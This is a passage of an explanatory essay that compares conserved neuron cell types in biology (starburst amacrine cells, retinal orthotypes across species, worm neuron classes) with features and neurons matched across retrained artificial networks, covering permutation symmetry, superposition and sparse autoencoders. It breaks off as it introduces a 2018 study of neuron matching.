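# Features matched across neural networks as a stand-in for conserved cell types

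## What do cell types give neuroscience that artificial networks lack?

Neuroscientists sort neurons into cell types by their gene expression, shape, connections, physiology and development. The same types recur across animals and often across species, so what a laboratory learns about a type in one mouse holds for other mice and may well hold for monkeys. Artificial neural networks have no such ready-made types. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, have therefore looked for components that recur across networks, hoping these could play the role that cell types play in neuroscience.

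The starburst amacrine cell of the retina shows how useful a cell type can be to neuroscience. *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity* (Yoshimatsu and Baden, 2024) describes a flat cell without an axon, whose dendrites (the branches on which a neuron collects its input) spread out from the middle. Many amacrine cells release the transmitter GABA, but in mammals only the starburst cell also releases acetylcholine, so a stain for ChAT, the enzyme that makes acetylcholine, distinguishes it from its neighbours. Each dendrite responds more strongly to something moving from the cell body towards the tip than to something moving back, and other cells use input from these dendrites to signal direction to the brain. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed the starburst cells of mice and rabbits.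 The cells downstream stopped distinguishing directions, and the animals lost the reflex by which the eyes follow a moving scene.

Because the starburst amacrine cell has a description, a laboratory can find it again in another species. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* describes a search for it in the macaque, where nobody had yet recorded the cell's visual signals. The experimenters targeted small round cell bodies about 8 micrometres across, filled them with dye, and confirmed each cell by its branching and its response to light. Some other amacrine cells looked similar, but their physiology distinguished them from starbursts. *Defining morphologically and genetically distinct GABAergic/cholinergic amacrine cell subtypes* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a zebrafish counterpart that carries the same marker gene, *sox2*, as the mammalian cell. Yoshimatsu and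 Baden conclude that the type is at least 400 million years old, because that is when the ancestors of zebrafish and mammals diverged.

The name also gives many laboratories a common object to work on, so nobody has to ask whether they mean the same type of cell. The Jackson Laboratory, which supplies research animals, lists under number 006410 a mouse that makes an enzyme called Cre wherever the ChAT gene is active. Cre switches on a second gene of the experimenter's choice. A Canadian laboratory used this mouse to cut the starburst cells' release of GABA (*The functional organization of excitation and inhibition in the dendrites*). A Yale laboratory used it to put a light-sensitive channel into the cells (*Receptoral Mechanisms for Fast Cholinergic Transmission in Direction-Selective Retinal Circuitry*), and a Berkeley laboratory used it to target starburst cells together with their partners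 (*Differential Expression Analysis Identifies Candidate Synaptogenic Molecules for Wiring Direction-Selective Circuits*). With the right second gene, the method can also kill cells of this type and spare their neighbours, as in *A segregated cortical stream for retinal direction selectivity*.

### Why a neuron's number means nothing

An artificial network computes its output in stages called layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs are good. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting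 weights. Two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights, even though they use the same architecture and data.

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂x + b₂)

Each neuron adds aσ(wx + b) to the output, where σ is ReLU, w and b are the neuron's incoming weight and bias, and a is its outgoing weight. Suppose neuron 1 has w = 1, b = 0, a = 2, and neuron 2 has w = −1, b = 1, a = 3. For x = 0.5 the output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Swapping the neurons, along with all their weights, only reorders the two terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for every x. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this permutation symmetry in the same way for a layer of any width. A neuron's number therefore gives its place in a list and no information about what the neuron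 does.

For hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives at least n₁! × n₂! × … × n_L! ways to relabel the neurons without changing the network's function, a result that goes back to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A single layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. With ReLU, a neuron's scale is also arbitrary, because doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function the same.

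Nothing makes training settle on the same order of neurons in every run. The usual way of drawing random starting weights favours no neuron over another, and the training steps treat all neurons in a layer alike. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the particular starting weights drawn therefore determine which neuron ends up with which job. The paper also studies networks in which the designer removes this symmetry, for instance by freezing some weights at random values that stay the same in every run. A given job may then require much larger weights in one neuron than in another, and since training tends to lead to small weights, the same neuron can get the same job each time. Designers can therefore give neurons a fixed identity, but neurons in ordinary networks do not have one.

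Experimenters can identify a starburst cell by traits they can observe without first working out what the cell computes. At least one of these traits is tied to how the cell develops. When Li and colleagues disrupted *sox2* in zebrafish, the fish lost the *sox2* type but kept its look-alike. An artificial neuron, by contrast, consists only of its weights, and training sets all of them.

Artificial networks do have a few landmarks. Layers come in a fixed order, so depth can be compared across networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared language models trained from five seeds and found that a neuron's closest counterpart in another model tended to be at a similar depth. A transformer, the architecture of current language models, also contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head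 has its own weight matrices, so it is clearly separated from the others, but *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that heads within a layer can be swapped just as neurons can. The firmest landmarks are the model's inputs and outputs. A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a given token has the same entry in every run that uses that vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues could therefore describe one neuron as making the whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, less likely as the next token. Such landmarks narrow the search for a matching neuron but do not single out one among the thousands in a layer.

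### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The neuron also may not be the right thing to look for. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treated the feature as the basic component of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. They identified each feature with a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found many neurons that each represented one feature, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

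One cause of this is superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several features. Olah and colleagues watched it happen in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a layer's activations form a list of m numbers, h, and

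h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where f₁ to f_d are the strengths of the d features on the present input and w₁ to w_d are their directions. When d is larger than m the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a reading of one feature picks up something of the others.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features that share one number: h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, without error unless both are present, when they cancel and both appear absent. If each is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, this happens on one input in ten thousand. Sparse (rarely active) features can therefore share space with little error. A purely linear readout does far worse, never capturing more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. However, a polysemantic neuron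 does not prove superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated by 45 degrees relative to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features remain perfectly separate.

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It has two steps:

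encoder: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero. Here σ is ReLU or a relative of it; *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), for example, uses a version with a separate threshold for each entry. The decoder then builds ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fixes all of them at length 1, so that the size of an entry in z says how much of its direction to add. If only entries 17 and 402 are active, with values 3 and 1, then ĥ is three times column 17 plus column 402 plus the bias. Training minimises

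‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes active entries, in the simplest version by counting them, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error.

Each entry of z is called a latent, as in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). A latent has an encoder part, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to ĥ. An SAE's dictionary is the full list of latents it has learned. A latent is the SAE's estimate of a feature, which belongs to the network being studied. The estimate can be poor, and Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature into several latents. An SAE is itself a network with hidden neurons and a seed. Swapping two latents, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, leaves ĥ unchanged, so latent 402 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 402 in another.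 Matching latents across SAEs therefore poses the same problem as matching neurons across networks.

### The hope of a periodic table

The proposal is to find units that recur across networks and treat them as types. A unit is any component one might look for in another network, such as a neuron, an attention head or a feature. Matching is the rule that pairs units of one network or dictionary with units of another. A successful match is called a correspondence, whatever the reason the two units are alike.

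The proposal rests on a hypothesis that Olah and colleagues called universality, which holds that different networks learn the same features and circuits. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They asked readers to imagine a biology in which every species had its own unrelated anatomy, and whether anyone would then study animals other than humans and a few domestic ones. If universality holds in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over between models and others do not.

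They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image models of different design, and they called this evidence anecdotal. They put the claim forward as deliberate speculation and cited Theodor Schwann's cell theory as a precedent. Two of Schwann's three claims of 1839 survive, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. A companion article, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, began the cataloguing by sorting the model's first 1,056 neurons into groups. It introduces the groups with the story of Mendeleev shuffling cards of the chemical elements.

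Gurnee and colleagues applied the idea to language models, describing a periodic table of neural circuits that a program could consult automatically when someone examines a new model. They also argued that if important features recur across models, researchers can use recurrence to find them, and that spending months analyzing one model by hand makes little sense if circuits differ completely between models. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, expected universality to be at least partly true, so that each universal feature would provide a "stable foothold" in models that do not exist yet.

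Olah makes the comparison with biology most directly in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He says that animals have very similar anatomies because of evolution, and that networks also form many of the same parts, even when their data and architecture differ. Evolution here could mean either descent from a common ancestor or independent arrival at the same solution. A later note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), adopts the second meaning.

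### Four tests for a type

Biologists require more than resemblance to call two cells the same type, and the starburst cell suggests four tests that a unit matched across networks would have to pass to serve the purpose a cell type does.

The first is recurrence, which means that researchers find the same unit in each new specimen. A laboratory that examines another mouse retina expects to find starburst cells, and their absence would be a notable finding. For networks, the equivalent of a new specimen is a new training run, and a match between two runs is only initial evidence of recurrence. A rule that pairs each unit with its most similar partner always returns a match, even a poor one, so the test needs a standard of similarity that a unit can fail to meet.

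Independent kinds of evidence should also agree on a cell type. Shape, transmitter, marker gene and response to light all identify the starburst cell. When such evidence disagrees, as with the macaque look-alikes, the disagreement is informative. Most matches between artificial units rest only on the two units being active on the same inputs. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated and still be different features. Better evidence is available in principle. For curve detectors in InceptionV1, they gave seven arguments, including ones based on artificial test images, the weights that build the detector, the later features that use it, and a replacement whose weights they set by hand.

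A third requirement is that identifying a unit should let us predict, at least roughly, what it does. Even in biology, a cell's identity is only strong evidence of its function, and it can mislead over a long evolutionary distance. The starburst cells of mouse, rabbit and macaque share a preference for outward motion, even though Wu and colleagues gave their model of the mouse cell about four times as many input cells as their model of the macaque cell. In zebrafish the measured preference is weak, and Yoshimatsu and Baden consider it possible that fish detect direction mainly by other means. The natural test in an artificial network is to remove or amplify the unit and see whether the output changes as it did in the other network. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from testing whether a feature can be read out of the activations, since a network may contain information that it never uses.

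The last test is whether findings accumulate, which is why the other tests matter. Roska (2019), in *The first steps in vision*, reports that *FRMD7*, a gene defective in a hereditary form of nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), is active in starburst cells in the retina, and that mice with the mutation lose the horizontal eye-following reflex, as human patients do. *Starburst amacrine cells, involved in visual motion perception, lose their synaptic input* reports that the cells degenerate in people with Parkinson's disease. Anatomists use the two thin layers containing the cells' dendrites as the most common depth marker for other neurons in that part of the retina, according to Mu, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Special nuclear layer contacts between starburst amacrine cells in the mouse retina*. Geneticists, pathologists and anatomists can therefore add to what is known about the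 same cell type even if they have never met. A matched feature would pass this test if a finding about it in one model saved researchers work on the next.

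## How do biologists decide that neurons in two brains are the same type?

For most of the history of neuroscience, biologists compared neurons by shape, position and electrical response. Large comparisons now usually start from gene expression, or how strongly a cell is using each of its genes, because laboratories can measure it for thousands of genes in many thousands of cells. *Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* (Hahn, Monavarfeshani et al., 2023) used gene expression to compare retinal neurons across 17 species: humans, two other primates, four rodents, three hoofed mammals, an opossum, a ferret, a tree shrew, a chicken, a lizard, a zebrafish and a sea lamprey (a jawless fish).

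All these retinas contain the same six classes of cell. Photoreceptors sense light. Horizontal, bipolar and amacrine cells process the signal, and ganglion cells send the result to the brain. The sixth class, Müller glia, are not neurons. Some classes divide into subclasses. Photoreceptors are either rods or cones, and bipolar cells are either ON or OFF, depending on whether light excites or quiets them. The finest division is the type. For example, the starburst cell is a type of amacrine cell.

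### From single cells to orthotypes

Researchers first put each cell, or its nucleus, into its own droplet, where a bead labels the RNA with a barcode. After sequencing, the barcodes identify which cell each RNA molecule came from. This gives a table of RNA counts with a row for each gene and a column for each cell. Hahn and colleagues scaled every column to a total of 10,000 and took logarithms. If 3 of a cell's 6,000 molecules come from a certain gene, the scaled count is 5 and the entry becomes ln(1 + 5), or about 1.8.

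They then clustered the cells of each species separately. They took the 2,000 genes whose expression varied most, compressed them into 20 combined measures, linked each cell to its nearest neighbours on those measures, and used an algorithm to find tightly connected groups. They used known marker genes to assign each group to a class. Within each class, they split the cells too finely on purpose, then merged clusters they could not tell apart by gene expression. Each remaining cluster represents one type, or sometimes a few closely related ones.

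Comparing clusters across species requires a shared list of genes. Hahn and colleagues kept only genes with exactly one counterpart in every species they were comparing. In zebrafish, whose genome contains many duplicated genes, they added the two copies together. Including more distantly related species left fewer genes to compare, from 6,693 for the 13 mammals to 4,560 for the 16 jawed vertebrates and 1,905 once they added the lamprey.

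When the researchers pooled the bipolar cells of all the mammals, the cells grouped by species, so they had to remove the species signal. They first limited each cluster to 200 cells so that common types would not dominate. They then used Seurat, a software package that finds pairs of cells from two species that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats the difference between them as an effect of species and subtracts it. Finally, they clustered the corrected cells again, without using the earlier cluster labels, and called the resulting groups orthotypes.

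The final step was to check which orthotypes the cells of each original cluster had been grouped into. The bipolar cells formed 14 orthotypes, and 172 of the 190 mammalian clusters (91%) each had most of their cells in a single orthotype. Of the 15 bipolar types known in mice, 13 each had their own orthotype, and two rare, closely related types shared one.

Cells from different species grouped together, but this is weak evidence on its own because the correction assumes that the species share some types. The stronger evidence is that known types stayed apart after the correction and that the groups led to a new prediction. Mice have a bipolar type called BC1B, which withdraws its dendrite soon after birth and so loses contact with the photoreceptors. Nobody had found it in another species. In 10 of the 13 mammals, and in the chicken and the lizard, Hahn and colleagues found a cluster that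 fell only into the BC1B group. Anatomists can now use the cluster's marker genes to look for the cell itself.

The results for ganglion cells were weaker. They formed 21 orthotypes, and 329 of 408 clusters (81%) each fell mainly into a single orthotype. The number of groups also depended more on the resolution setting, which controls how finely the algorithm divides the cells, than it did for bipolar cells. Across a wide range of resolutions, bipolar cells formed 16 to 21 groups and ganglion cells formed 26 to 46. (The published totals are lower, presumably because the researchers also merged similar groups from different species.) Three other programs for removing the species signal gave consistent results for bipolar cells, but they produced more groups confined to one species and missed some known distinctions, so the researchers preferred Seurat. That choice is sensible, but it means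 that existing knowledge of cell types helped select the method used to recover them.

### Conservation falls from class to type

Cell classes vary the least across species. Hahn and colleagues found that a bipolar cell resembles the bipolar cells of other jawed vertebrates more than it resembles other classes of cell in its own retina. Rods, cones, ON bipolar cells and OFF bipolar cells also each grouped with their counterparts in other species. Types vary more, especially among ganglion cells. The mammals in the study averaged 14 bipolar types, with a standard deviation of 2, and 29 ganglion types, with a standard deviation of 10.

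Two studies of more distant animals show how much the number of types can differ within the same plan. *A cell atlas of the chick retina based on single-cell transcriptomics* (Yamagata, Yan and Sanes, 2021) reports 136 types in the chick, whose ancestors separated from those of mammals more than 300 million years ago. *Molecular characterization of the sea lamprey retina illuminates the evolutionary origin* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 74 in the lamprey, whose lineage split from jawed vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. The lamprey column below comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Yamagata and colleagues.

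| Number of types | Mouse | Macaque | Chick | Lamprey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptors | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Horizontal cells | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bipolar cells | 15 | 12 | 22 | 8 |
| Amacrine cells | 63 | 34 | 59 | 15 |
| Ganglion cells | 46 | 18 | 41 | 41 |

These counts depend partly on how many cells each laboratory sequenced, which was about 140,000 for the mouse, 40,000 for the chick and 21,000 for the lamprey. When Yamagata and colleagues left out a tenth of their amacrine cells, they found fewer types, so the chick probably has more than 59 amacrine types.

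Only a minority of chick cell types had a mammalian type as their closest relative. These included photoreceptors, an amacrine type that releases glutamate, a group of ganglion cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment, and starburst cells. The two chick starburst types grouped with the starburst cells of mice, macaques and humans, apart from all other amacrine cells. But the researchers found no close chick relative of the mouse ganglion cells that receive direction signals from starburst cells.

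Hahn and colleagues later compared more species and matched more of the chick's cells. Many chick bipolar clusters fell into the mammalian orthotypes, as did several from the lizard and a few from the zebrafish. They attribute much of the remaining gap to their data, which covered 13 mammals but only one bird, one reptile and one bony fish. When a comparison between such distantly related species finds no counterpart, the type may be absent, or the comparison may have been too weak to detect it.

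Wang and colleagues matched the lamprey's two photoreceptor types to mouse rods and cones. They also found starburst cells and ganglion cells like those that signal direction in other vertebrates, while most amacrine types and some ganglion types seem to have diversified separately. Two lamprey bipolar types matched the mouse's rod bipolar cells, which carry signals from rods, and they identified counterparts in zebrafish and chickens too. In Hahn and colleagues' analysis, however, the rod bipolar cells of chickens and zebrafish did not group with those of mammals. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues compared three broad subclasses of bipolar cell, and matches are easier to find at that level than among the 14 orthotypes into which Hahn and colleagues sorted the cells.

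### The midget cell and its mouse relatives

Over 80% of the ganglion cells in a human retina are midget cells, named for their tiny dendritic trees. They provide sharp vision, and biologists had long thought that only primates had them. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared mouse and macaque and found no mouse counterpart.

Comparing 17 species, Hahn and colleagues found that the ON and OFF midget cells, the most common ganglion cells in primates, fell into the same orthotypes as two mouse types called sustained alpha cells. The next most common, the ON and OFF parasol cells, matched two other mouse types, the transient alpha cells. A sustained cell keeps firing while a stimulus lasts, and a transient cell fires briefly when the stimulus changes. The match surprised the researchers because alpha cells are among the largest ganglion cells in the mouse, and the sustained alpha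 cells make up only about 2% of the mouse's ganglion cells.

Some mouse types that are not alpha cells fell into the same orthotypes, so clustering alone did not show which cells correspond. The researchers therefore used evidence that was not part of the clustering. The matched cells are alike in whether they respond to light or dark and in whether their response is sustained or transient. Their dendrites lie at corresponding depths in the retina, and they receive input from bipolar cells of the same orthotypes.

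A further test compared the geometry of gene expression. The average expression of each of the four primate types is a point in a space with one axis per gene. If mice have the same four types, their points should form roughly the same shape, shifted by whatever distinguishes mice from macaques in general. The researchers first tried 432 combinations drawn from 20 mouse types with known responses, and the four alpha cells fitted best by a wide margin. They then tried all 3,575,880 ordered choices of four from the mouse's 45 types, and the alpha cells, in the right order, came second. Hahn and colleagues dismissed the winning combination as biologically implausible. That seems fair, but the result shows that a search over millions of candidates can rank a wrong match first.

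If the match is right, midget cells and the mouse's sustained alpha cells descend from a type that the common ancestor of mammals already had. Both respond mainly to contrast, with little preference for particular patterns. But a midget cell covers a much smaller part of the scene than an alpha cell does, and these cells' share of the retina's output differs about fortyfold between primates and mice. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the cells became smaller and more numerous as primates came to rely on the cortex for vision. Someone who knew only the mouse cells could have predicted how a midget cell responds to a change in brightness, but hardly that sharp human vision would depend on midget cells.

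### Worm neurons that keep their identity and change their signals

Some animals have so few neurons that biologists can recognise the same ones in every individual. In certain molluscs, a pair of large serotonin-releasing cells helps to start feeding. According to *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, these cells have been traced back through more than 380 million years of evolution, further than any other single neuron.

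The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* allows the same comparison for a whole nervous system. Its neurons fall into 118 classes, which correspond to types in the retina, and many classes are a single left-right pair. Toker, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species*, sequenced the cells of *C. elegans* and two relatives, *C. briggsae* and *C. tropicalis*. The three species last shared an ancestor more than 45 million years ago. The researchers recovered 114 of the 118 classes in both *C. elegans* and *C. briggsae*, and 112 in *C. tropicalis*. They found the missing ones by inserting fluorescent markers into the worms' genes, so no species had lost a class.

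The best guide to a neuron's identity was its combination of active homeodomain genes, which encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations* reports that each type of *C. elegans* neuron has its own combination. Toker and colleagues found that these patterns had changed less between the species than those of any other family of transcription factors. They tagged two of these genes with a fluorescent protein and saw that each was active in the same neurons in all three species.

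The neurons' communication had changed much more. A neuron that releases glutamate in one species generally releases it in the others, and the same holds for acetylcholine, GABA and several other transmitters. But the species differ in which neurons have receptors for these transmitters, and more than half of the neuron types gained or lost the ability to respond to at least one. The species also differ in which neurons make and detect neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals over longer distances, though the overall neuropeptide network kept its dense structure. These results come from gene activity, so they show which signals a neuron is equipped to receive, but not how much the worms' behaviour changed as a result.

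### Shared descent or shared properties

Biologists also disagree about what a cell type is. Arendt, Musser and colleagues (2016), in *The origin and evolution of cell types*, define types by common descent rather than by likeness. For them, a type is a group of cells whose gene expression can evolve independently of that of other types. This independence comes from the type's own set of cooperating transcription factors, which they call the core regulatory complex. Under this definition, two cells can look and work alike and still be different types. *New hypotheses of cell type diversity and novelty* points out that the striped muscle cells of jellyfish and their relatives arose independently of those of most other animals, although the two kinds look alike.

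In a 2022 review focused on the mammalian brain, Zeng starts from the cells' properties and asks researchers to combine several kinds of measurement. These measurements do not always agree, so Zeng thinks exact boundaries are often impossible to draw. The essay *Cell types as species* adds that dividing continuous variation into clusters can involve subjective decisions, much as it does when biologists classify species by overall similarity.

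In practice the two views overlap a good deal. Zeng also regards cell types as products of evolution and recommends gene expression as a stand-in for descent. Those who follow Arendt and colleagues can't observe 300 million years of descent, so they must also infer it from similarity, above all in the genes that control a cell's identity. The difference matters when the evidence conflicts. If two cells behave alike but express different regulatory genes, Arendt and colleagues have a reason to separate them, whereas Zeng would weigh all the measurements and revise the classification as new ones are made.

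Descent has been hardest to establish in the forebrain. Mammals have a neocortex with six layers, while much of the corresponding region in birds and reptiles consists of clumps of neurons, and anatomists still disagree about which parts correspond. In *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, He, Streelman and Qiu (2026) compared 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates. To avoid discarding every gene without an exact counterpart, they grouped related genes into 5,419 sets and used the average activity of each set.

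Cells of the same broad kind, such as excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons or the cells that insulate nerve fibres, mostly grouped together across all eleven species. At a finer level, neurons from two regions of the bird forebrain resembled reptile neurons more than neurons of the mammalian neocortex. They also lay near cells from a fish region that other researchers have linked to mammalian areas next to the hippocampus. He and colleagues conclude that evolution has mostly modified existing cell types rather than created new ones. That conclusion is well supported for the broad kinds, but anatomists cannot use it to determine which bird neuron, if any, corresponds to a particular neuron in the neocortex. *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022), a comparison of the bearded dragon with the mouse, likewise reports conserved classes that contain both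 conserved and divergent types, and therefore rejects a simple division of the brain into old and new areas.

### Most cortical neurons have no functional category

Neuroscientists also name neurons after what they respond to, but in most of the mouse cortex these responses don't divide neurons into distinct groups. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions, recorded while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The researchers represented each neuron as a point with eight coordinates, which estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward, and movements of the wheel and whiskers.

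If neurons come in functional categories, these points should form clumps. But a clustering algorithm always returns clusters, even when the data have no clumps, so Posani and colleagues measured how well separated the clusters were and compared the result with artificial data that had the same averages and correlations but no clumps. Within single regions, only primary sensory areas, such as the main visual area, had better-separated clusters than the artificial data. Elsewhere the neurons responded to many different mixtures of the eight variables. Clumps did appear when the researchers pooled several regions, because neurons from different regions differ on average.

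The result bears on a long dispute, because some laboratories had reported distinct categories of neurons in the frontal cortex of rodents, including neurons that track an animal's confidence in a decision. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, one of the two senior researchers on the new analysis, suggests a possible reason: studies that lower a single electrode into the brain can miss quieter neighbouring neurons that respond to a range of things. Stefano Fusi, the other senior researcher, accepts that specialised neurons exist but calls them "the exceptions" in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, which announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in 2026.

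The analysis covers one task and eight variables, and on average the model explained only about 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Fusi acknowledges that categories might appear in richer situations. The researchers also did not measure gene expression, so two neurons with quite different responses may still belong to the same molecular type. The result is a problem for matching artificial units by their responses, because in much of the cortex responses alone would not sort neurons into types.

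### How far biology passes the four tests

Cell types recur most reliably within a species. Wang and colleagues found all 74 lamprey types in both of their samples. Across species, the result depends on how closely related the species are and how finely the cells are divided. Matching can fail even among mammals, where 18 bipolar clusters and 79 ganglion clusters did not map mainly to one orthotype.

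Independent lines of evidence agree well for a few thoroughly studied cells, such as the midget cell. For many orthotypes, gene expression is still the only evidence in most of the species. Hahn and colleagues could not sort amacrine cells into orthotypes because too few of them have reliable descriptions outside the best-studied animals. The starburst cell is unusually well characterised for an amacrine cell.

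A neuron's type only partly predicts its function. In worms, it predicts which transmitter a neuron releases much better than which ones the neuron can detect. For midget cells, it predicts how long a cell's response lasts much better than how much of the scene the cell covers.

Findings do accumulate, most clearly in the worms. Years of work on *C. elegans* mutants had identified the transcription factors that establish identity in 111 of the 118 types. Of the 62 genes involved, 60 have a single counterpart in both of the other species, and Toker and colleagues found that these counterparts were almost always active in the expected neurons. In the retina, the benefit is still mostly a hope. Glaucoma destroys ganglion cells, and Hahn and colleagues expect that researchers can now study how to protect midget ganglion cells by working on their relatives in laboratory animals. Knowledge can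 build up even when types are imperfectly defined. Zeng observes that most genetic tools for labelling or controlling neurons still reach whole classes, subclasses or mixtures of types, and that biologists have learned the vast majority of what they know about cell types and their functions from such tools.

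## Do the same neurons and attention heads appear when a network is trained again?

The simplest test of recurrence is to retrain a network from a new random seed. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this in *Convergent Learning* with an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, an influential 2012 network. They trained four copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The copies classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the held-out images correctly, but networks with such similar accuracy could still contain very different neurons.

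The first five layers of this network are convolutional, which means that each neuron is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Li and colleagues ran the same images through all four networks and compared each neuron x in one network with each neuron y in the same layer of another, using the correlation

r = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μ_y)] / (σₓσ_y)

where E is the average over images and positions, μ is a neuron's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. If r is 1, the two activations rise and fall exactly together, and if r is 0 they have no linear relation. Doubling a neuron's activation leaves r unchanged, which is useful because a ReLU neuron's scale is arbitrary. Correlation can miss relations that are not linear, so Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which measures how much one activation reveals about the other. Seven of the eight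 best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

### Pairing neurons one to one or with the best partner

The correlations alone do not determine which neurons to pair. Suppose two small networks have these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In this example, neuron A1 in network A has a correlation of 0.9 with B1 in network B and 0.3 with B2, while A2 has a correlation of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The simpler rule pairs each neuron in network A with the most similar neuron in network B, so A1 and A2 both get B1. One-to-one matching uses each neuron only once and maximizes the sum of the correlations. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.3 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. A1 therefore gets a poor match, even though B1 is an excellent one. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when two networks use different numbers of neurons for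 the same job. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, the sixth will be paired with something almost unrelated.

For most neurons in the first layer the two rules chose the same partner, especially where the correlation was high. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and looked like near-perfect copies, while the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Deeper layers matched less well:

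| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A neuron that matches no single neuron in another network might still correspond to a combination of them. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the same layer of another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Predictions were poor in the deeper layers even without the penalty, with an average error of 0.478 in the fourth layer compared with 0.170 in the first. The best penalty setting reduced the fourth layer's error only to 0.423. The researchers could not tell whether the deeper features really differed or whether their method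 had failed to find the right weights.

They also looked for groups of neurons in one network that correspond to groups in the other. They linked neurons with similar activations, both within and between networks, then used spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. In one group, four neurons from the first network and three from the second all responded to green objects. One-to-one matching would leave one of the four without a proper match.

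Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. They also found that small groups of neurons in two networks can carry the same information but divide it differently among their members.

### A stricter test finds almost no matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. John Hopcroft was an author of both papers, but the later one calls the earlier methods "somewhat heuristic" and replaces them with a formal definition of a match.

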